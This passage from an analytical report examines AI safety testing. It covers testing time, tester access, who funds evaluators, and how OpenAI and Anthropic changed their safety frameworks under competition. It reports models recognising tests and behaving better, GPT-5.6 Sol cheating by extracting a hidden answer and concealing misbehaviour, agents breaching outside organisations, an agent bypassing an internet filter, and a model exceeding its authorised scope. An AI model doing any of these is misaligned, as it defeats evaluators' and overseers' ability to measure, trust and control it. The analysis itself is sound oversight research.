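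### An audit trail for every leaderboard

Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score should come with an account of how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. Any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest should also get its own score. He wants the same for developers' private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal coding test but didn't disclose what was in the test.

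OpenAI did part of this in 2024, when it published its reviewers' instructions and their verdicts on every task they had examined. The "get_annotation" task still passed the review. A record of the review would not have exposed the problem, but a list of the details each test requires probably would have, because anyone could have checked whether that name appeared in the issue.

OpenAI published its conclusions from the 2026 audits but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders could have used those verdicts to recalculate every model's score without the 82 flawed tasks and see whether OpenAI's models gained on Anthropic's. They could also have compared OpenAI's list with Brand and Denain's. The tasks were already public, so keeping them secret was little reason to withhold the verdicts.

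Public records have helped before. NIST, the US standards institute, reports that after outsiders learned that models could read later fixes in a project's history, SWE-bench's stored logs allowed them to work out how this loophole had affected the leaderboard. But Martinez (2025) found that the records left the origin and design of many submitted systems unclear because the leaderboard did not require detailed documentation. The organisers of Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, plan to go further. Their *Leaderboard integrity update* says an AI judge will check every successful run for cheating, submitters can challenge its findings, and the judge's code will be public.

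Contamination is harder to document because only the developer can search its training data. Rivals and customers would have to trust its account of what it found. A second score on "clean" tasks can also mislead if the cleaning fixes only one of the two faults, as in the example above.

A fixed set of public tasks becomes a less valid test over time, however well it is documented. Wohnig and colleagues propose keeping new tasks secret, replacing a fixed share of them in every round and releasing the old ones for inspection. Jimenez and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that their method could continually supply new tasks created after a model was trained, but SWE-bench Verified kept the same 500 tasks.

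## Safety testing before release: time, access and who runs the tests

Anyone with access to a released model can rerun SWE-bench and correct a wrong score. But a dangerous-capability evaluation is most useful before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. At that point only the developer and the testers it invites can use the model, and in 2025 and 2026 several outside testers had a week or less to do so.

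### How a test reaches a verdict

Testers start with a risk model, which describes who might use the AI system to cause harm and how. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) gives the example of a biology novice who wants to engineer a harmful pathogen. The testers then choose tasks that bear on this risk, such as helping the novice work out why a laboratory procedure failed. They build a harness to run the model on these tasks, try different prompts and decide which results would count as dangerous. If the model refuses to answer, they have to get around the refusal, because an attacker might manage that too. A developer can make this easier by providing a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

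According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, developers' own teams typically assess a model's capabilities first and its safeguards second, and outsiders can contribute to both stages.

Testers need time to find out whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because the harness crashed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build a harness for the model or rerun failed tests, so they often find only the obvious problems. A rate limit, which caps how much testers can use the model in a given time, reduces the number of attempts they can make. This matters most for tasks the model can do only occasionally.

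Suppose a test consists of 50 simulated cyberattacks, and the developer has promised stronger safeguards if the model can complete at least 40% of them. The model succeeds in half of its attempts on 10 of the attacks, in one attempt out of 10 on another 20, and never on the last 20. If it gets one attempt at each attack, it completes seven on average, or 14%, so the developer releases it without the extra safeguards.

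A real attacker can try again. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. Ten attempts raise the chance on the middle 20 tasks from 10% to 65%, so the same model now completes 23 of the 50 tasks, or 46%, which puts it over the threshold.

If the testers have four working days, need two to set up, and share a connection that allows 100 attempts a day, they can make four attempts per task. The table compares this arrangement with others. In the last row, the developer supplies a better harness that raises the success rate on the middle 20 tasks from 10% to 30%.

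| Testing arrangement | Attempts per task | Tasks completed at least once | Extra safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 1 | 14% | No |
| Four days, shared connection | 4 | 33% | No |
| Four days, three times the connection | 12 | 49% | Yes |
| Twenty days, shared connection | 36 | 59% | Yes |
| Four days, shared connection, better harness | 4 | 49% | Yes |

More attempts don't always make a test more realistic. An attacker who is detected may get no second chance, and a novice with 10 different answers to a biology question may be unable to tell which one is right. Testers therefore have to decide how many attempts a real attacker would have, and they need enough time and access to make that many. Even after 50 failures at the same task, the true success rate could be almost 6% per attempt, at 95% confidence, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly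 succeed.

### The *Financial Times* report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to test new models. GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The newspaper's sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one person then testing models called the change "reckless".

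The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints. OpenAI had committed to tests in which specialists fine-tune a model (train it further) on material about, say, biological weapons, to see how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. It had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini supports this complaint, since it gives such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, and then kept developing the model. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

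OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning tests and that it documented its methods openly. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

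The sources were anonymous, and comparing one model from 2023 with one from 2025 does not establish a trend. Automation can also shorten testing without making it worse. But METR, which tested o3 for OpenAI, made a similar complaint under its own name that month. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR did its testing in a relatively short time with simple harnesses, and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores.

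### Testing times since then

Developers and evaluators have disclosed some testing times, but they measure them in different ways.

| Model | Release | Who tested | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | All testing | Six months |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 | April 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, according to the *Financial Times* |
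| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | Four business days |

The figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 come from METR, and those for the Claude models come from Charnock and colleagues. The last row comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days for its work and reduced the scope to fit, but it then received four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

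GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 offer the most useful comparison, because METR tested both for OpenAI. METR had one week to test GPT-4.5 and, within six months and during the same investment boom, four weeks to test GPT-5. Two cases are too few to show that OpenAI had become more generous, but they do not fit a steady decline in testing time.

Every figure except GPT-4's is at or below 20 business days, the minimum appropriate for most evaluations under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. AEF-1, a standard adopted by a group of evaluators, also states that independent testing often needs at least 20. But longer testing takes up the developer's staff and delays the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the testers' version no longer matches the final one.

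A minimum testing period set by law would stop a developer from gaining time on its rivals by testing for fewer days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a period that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would first send an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, and could then use that exact version only for safety tests until the period ended. The wait would apply even to use inside the company, where a dangerous model could already do harm. But the rule would set only the length of testing, so a developer could still assign few people to it for most of the period.

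### What invited testers can see

Extra testing time helps less if testers have a poor connection to the model. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they had days to test models where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They said they often shared one rate-limited connection with other testers, so they quickly reached its limit and could not run large tests before the release.

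Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal data and fine-tune the model. White-box access lets them inspect the whole model. Most outside testers get only black-box access.

Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. While producing an answer, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. A tester who can see those probabilities can estimate how likely a short dangerous answer is without asking the same question a thousand times. But the same data can help a rival work out how the developer built the model, so developers have a legitimate reason for caution. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and confidentiality agreements could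 control most of that risk.

In June 2026, METR (2026) described one of the better arrangements, used for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, the model's unedited reasoning and answers to questions about risk. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR says the review only looked for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

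Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to the short deadlines and limited connections.

Good tests have also become expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

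### System cards that came late or not at all

People outside a developer usually learn about its safety tests from the system card, and developers have published some cards after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the model card in April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August.

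When a card came out late, customers had to choose a model before they could read about its risks, though the developer may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up. Even cards published on time often give few details of how the developer reached its results, evaluators told NPR.

Commercial priorities also affect what goes into the documents. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Goswami and colleagues (2025) studied how developers and outsiders assess social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' own reporting was sparse and had declined on bias and environmental impact. The researchers learned in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help to sell the product or satisfy a rule. These findings are consistent with competition crowding out unprofitable testing, but the study concerns social impacts, and developers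 may have moved some of the effort to tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Who runs the tests and who pays for them

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 by outsiders, or roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations appear in the cards of several developers, and some of them receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

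The outside evaluators' funding comes largely from a small group of foundations, companies and governments that appear throughout the network. Some overlap would occur by chance. If 10 evaluators each drew one of five funders at random, the most common funder would support at least four of them more than half the time. The study therefore compared the concentration of funding with what chance would produce, and found it significantly higher.

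The map includes only relationships that evaluators and funders disclose. It also starts from the system cards, so the 68% covers only tests that developers chose to cite and might leave out outside tests with unwelcome results. Counting evaluations gives a two-day check the same weight as a month of work, and a single figure for all 75 cards doesn't show whether the internal share rose or fell as the market grew.

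Internal testing lets developers find weaknesses during training and fix them before release, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out. Developers also have much of the necessary expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues accept the case for internal testing but warn of conflicts of interest, both for developers and for outside evaluators that depend on them for repeat business.

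METR avoids that pressure by taking no payment for its evaluations, although it accepts free access and computing from developers. According to NPR, it acknowledges that this encourages "a cordial relationship with AI companies" and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid among people with the right expertise.

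Several evaluators that depend on the same foundation could lose their income at once. This is a greater risk than bias, because a foundation that sells no AI has no obvious interest in flattering results. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6 million from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, between March 2025 and October 2026. Government money may be steadier. The UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

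### When a model recognises the test

A safety test can mislead even when evaluators have enough time and money, because a model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown low rates of deception in Apollo's tests.

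METR faced a related problem when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated during testing. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if it left them out.

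METR considered none of these figures reliable. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but without a reliable independent measurement, it had to base that conclusion partly on the general trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

More testing time would help distinguish these problems from commercial pressure. If a model looks more dangerous after a longer test with more attempts, the first test was too short. If its behaviour changes when testers remove the signs of a test, it probably recognised the earlier test. The causes can also combine, because testers with four days are unlikely to build a test that looks like ordinary use.

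Better behaviour in later models could be misleading. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, was more confident about 2026 models. He told NPR there was strong evidence that they were not cheating in pursuit of long-term goals.

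The effects of test recognition could easily be mistaken for a cyclical bias. As models become more capable, they probably recognise more tests, so safety results could become more flattering throughout a boom for reasons unrelated to money. The reporting gap would not reveal this, because test recognition could distort the developer's results and an independent evaluator's equally. Unlike a bias caused by the market, however, this one should persist in a downturn.

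### Testing and the market

Nobody seems to have published a time series of testing time, or of the share of tests run by outsiders, that covers both a boom and a downturn. The *Financial Times* account fits the hypothesis that competition in a boom shortens tests, but the known testing times since then are scattered and concern different evaluators.

The number of published evaluations is no better a guide. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists one report in 2023, three in 2024, nine in 2025 and two in 2026 up to 22 September. METR has also moved into other work, including a pilot report on frontier risks, so the fall does not mean it tests less. Three of the 2025 reports involved no company, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

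Booms and downturns could each both help and hurt testing. In a boom, developers hurry to release models, while foundations and governments can afford more evaluators. In a downturn, developers might release fewer models and allow more days to test each one, but have fewer people to do the testing. Researchers who counted only the days would then think testing had improved, even if the total work had shrunk. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra is more useful because it gives the agreed time, the actual time and the reduction in scope. If other evaluators publish the same details for every release, researchers will eventually be able to compare testing in booms and downturns.

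## Safety thresholds under competition: the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI

However thorough a safety test is, someone still has to compare the result with a threshold to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own thresholds, judge their own models against them and can change the thresholds at any time. Both loosened parts of their frameworks during the investment boom, citing what rivals were doing or might do. In the summer of 2026, with investment still high, both also paused some of their work, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release.

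### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then add safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development as well.

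OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can rule on whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. The scores alone do not determine the ruling, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's top leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

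Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards if its model completes at least 40% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and the model completes 49%. The developer can avoid the cost of those safeguards in several ways.

| What the developer does | Self-reported score | Independent score | Threshold | Stronger safeguards? | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | 49% | 49% | 40% | Yes | 0 |
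| Runs a weaker test | 33% | 49% | 40% | No | −16 |
| Raises the threshold | 49% | 49% | 60% | No | 0 |
| Redefines "stronger safeguards" | 49% | 49% | 40% | In name only | 0 |

Independent testing can reveal that a developer has weakened its own test, but not that it has raised the safety threshold. When the threshold is raised, every published score is still correct, and a reader has to compare two versions of the policy to notice the change. Raising a threshold can also be the right decision, for instance if the developer has learned that a model scoring 40% gives real attackers little help. It looks more suspicious when a model is about to cross the old threshold and the developer has no new evidence about the danger.

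A developer can also drop a whole risk category. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would rely on its usage rules instead. Persuasion scores can therefore no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. Fortune (2025) notes that studies have found chatbots highly persuasive, though this is not necessarily dangerous.

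### OpenAI's clause on rivals

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

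There is a reasonable case for letting OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker, because once attackers can get the same help from the rival, strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent few attacks and still inconvenience honest users. But the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as more developers lower their safeguards. If a rival's safeguards stop 20% of misuse and OpenAI's stop 90%, OpenAI could cut that to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. A third developer with a similar clause could then make the same argument, and the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

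Because OpenAI must announce the change, outsiders can see when it uses the clause. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges a set of safeguards, but the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this separately.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It raises concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cyberattacks, and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model that reached Critical, the highest level. As of April 2025, the framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not define the safeguards that would allow development to resume. According to the framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that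 level.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment, which required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but until then the promise applied regardless of what its rivals did.

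Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress, in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will match their safety, delaying if necessary. Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close rival has weak safeguards.

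That last situation is most likely in a boom, when plentiful money keeps several developers near the frontier. If a downturn ruined its rivals, Anthropic might be left in the lead and again obliged to delay. OpenAI's clause could have a similar effect, because having more well-funded rivals makes it more likely that one of them will release something dangerous. In both cases, the standard could change with market conditions even if the policy's wording stayed the same. This remains a possibility, and Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

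Anthropic (2026) attributed the change partly to the weakness of its tests. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for more dangerous models, and cited a RAND report that describes the highest standard of model security as "currently not possible".

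Anthropic's other reason was competition. In the policy, it argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

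thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. Some now regard developers' safety commitments in general as worthless, and ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The policy change may also matter beyond the industry, because safety frameworks have served as a foundation for AI regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

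Anthropic's best defence is that it could have kept the pledge on paper and made the safeguards for its higher danger levels easy to meet, because it had never defined most of them. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also took on new duties, including publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must approve any such report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway.

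The timing is harder to interpret. On 10 February, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. A company might abandon a rule at that point because complying with it was about to become expensive, or because the company had discovered that nobody could apply it.

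### Smaller changes to the wording

Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions and its reasons for them. The last column below is a judgement about the direction of each change.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | The shorter interval led to rushed testing | Looser |
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own triggers more tests, not automatic safeguards | The original threshold was too low to justify stronger safeguards | Looser |
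| March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced states develop weapons | To clarify when models need more than the existing safeguards | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The main dangers do not depend on employees stealing a model | Looser |
| April 2026 | The trust can request an outside review of a risk report | None given | Tighter |
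| May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To describe the threat better | Mixed |
| July 2026 | New threshold for automated AI research | To capture the start of rapid self-improvement | Probably looser |

Some of these changes came just when the old rule was causing difficulties. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and in the same announcement it doubled the interval between evaluations. It narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. Neither change proves bad faith, since three days is a trivial delay and a company may well notice that a requirement is badly written only when it has to meet it.

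The 2026 changes show how hard it can be to tell whether a new threshold is stricter. In February, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lowers the required damage to the level of COVID-19 or worse. But the model must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred of the world's leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could do everything from designing the weapon to using it. A model that gave such a team substantial help without replacing the specialist might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

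Anthropic's February threshold for AI research was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. A model could cross the July threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or by helping to double the overall rate of progress in a way that seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic explained that a constant rate of progress would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

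Suppose researchers make 10 units of progress a year before they have capable AI tools. Then the easy ideas run out, and they would make only 4 a year without the tools but still make 10 with them. AI has made progress two and a half times as fast as it would otherwise be, yet the observed rate has not doubled. Anthropic's reason for ignoring this case is sound if it only wants to detect runaway progress, since a steady rate is little sign of that. But a company that wanted to know how much its researchers depended on AI would need to compare their progress with what they would achieve without it.

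### Pauses and a shelved model

The boom continued through the summer of 2026. By September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. Yet from July onwards both OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work.

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some of the final training of its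 latest models for two weeks. The largest planned final training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities in this area. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not contain a standard for them, so OpenAI needed one by early September. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* suggests OpenAI was revising its rules in August. If it wrote the standard then, it already knew that Astra would have to meet it.

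Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Neither of the two situations in which it had promised to delay was publicly known to have arisen, but since April Anthropic had stated explicitly in its policy that it might also pause in other circumstances.

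On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Days later it emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

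### Caution, pressure or advertising

Sincere caution explains OpenAI's most expensive decision well, which was to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Customers would probably have bought the model, and AI models earn most of their money soon after release. Caution also explains why OpenAI acted on the September incident, which took place inside its own training system. It explains less well why the largest training run restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, although OpenAI may have finished its safeguards by then.

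Fear of the consequences could have led to the same decisions. The attack on Hugging Face harmed another company and became public. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed a wider inquiry into AI developers. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* reports that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. A company in that position has good reason to avoid another incident, whether or not it worries about the danger.

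The dates fit both explanations, because an incident gives a developer new information about its models as well as bad publicity. A pause after an incident that outsiders could never have discovered would be better evidence of caution. The September case comes closest, but OpenAI was already under scrutiny and might have expected the incident to become public.

Advertising could plausibly explain the Critical label. A model that could threaten hardened computer systems sounds valuable to customers, and OpenAI announced the label two days before the release. It also advertised Astra as the best model for cybersecurity and other fields. But the label had some basis. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The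 Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

Advertising is a much weaker explanation for the shelved model, because a developer can profit from looking powerful but less obviously from looking unable to control its products. A model that ignores its instructions is a liability to a business customer, and OpenAI earns nothing from a product it does not sell. The pauses also drew attention to failures in OpenAI's own security.

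### An experiment with racing players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a way to study such decisions without guessing at companies' motives. Volunteers, paired online, each played a company racing the other to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending before each additional one, for an average of nine.

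The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. With *n* Unsafe choices in *T* rounds, the chance of this was

*q* = *p*ₘₐₓ × *n*/*T*.

The maximum risk, *p*ₘₐₓ, was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even at 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds could beat an opponent who always played Safe while facing only a 10% chance of a setback.

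The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would be safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the two groups' averages differed by less than 3% of a standard deviation (*d* = −0.027, *p* = 0.84). A player's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either.

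The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that players did not behave as their original model predicted. That group differed from the 60% group by 0.34 standard deviations and from the 90% group by 0.32, which are small to moderate effects. According to one caption, Unsafe play was more common at the higher risks, but the signs of the test statistics and the rest of the analysis imply the opposite.

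The paper's main conclusions come from unplanned, exploratory analyses. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence that players who fall behind choose Unsafe more often is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of Unsafe play by about a quarter (*p* = 0.048), but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's first choice (*p* = 0.11). In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

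The planned type of regression, which allows some pairs to be generally less safe than others, also weakens the result on opponents. The coefficient falls from about 0.6 to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Players who choose Unsafe after their opponents do may therefore be partly copying them, but they may also belong to pairs in which both often play Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

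The experiment provides little evidence about whether competition makes companies less safe, because every player had a rival and the researchers never varied the competition. They also did not vary the prize, which would have been closer to comparing a boom with a downturn. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a dangerous AI model can hurt people outside the company. The players were also strangers in a short game, without staff, regulators or a reputation to protect.

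The paper's most useful idea for companies is a strategy of starting Safe and then copying the opponent. In simulations with strong pressure to imitate successful players, this strategy did best when the maximum risk was 90%, while always choosing Unsafe did best at 10%. Anthropic promises to match competitors that are demonstrably safe, and OpenAI allows itself to relax if a rival is careless. Both policies are cautious versions of copying. If the simulations are any guide, such a policy works best when the developer itself suffers serious consequences from its failures, and public incidents and investigations may have made those consequences more serious in 2026. However, the human players were no safer at 90% than at 60%, which is a reason for doubt.

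### Did the boom lower safety standards?

Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause during the boom and named competition as a reason. OpenAI's clause on rivals is also evidence that booms lower safety standards. But within six months of Anthropic's change, and before any fall in investment, both companies had paused work that they could have continued. High investment alone cannot explain why the companies first loosened their rules and then became more careful.

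A comparison with credit ratings suggests one reason for the difference. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, a rating agency becomes careless in a boom partly because few borrowers default, so its mistakes stay hidden. In AI, a boom creates more opportunities for visible failures, because developers spend more, train more capable models and give them more to do. A boom could therefore both weaken the written rules and produce the incidents that make developers cautious. This is only a hypothesis, because the evidence covers just two companies and one boom.

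The companies weakened lasting commitments, while their pauses were only temporary. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. If it publishes those safeguards and the test results that persuaded it, outsiders can judge whether the models became safer or the standard became easier to meet.

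## AI in downturns: the reports of 1966 and 1973 and the sell-off of November 2026

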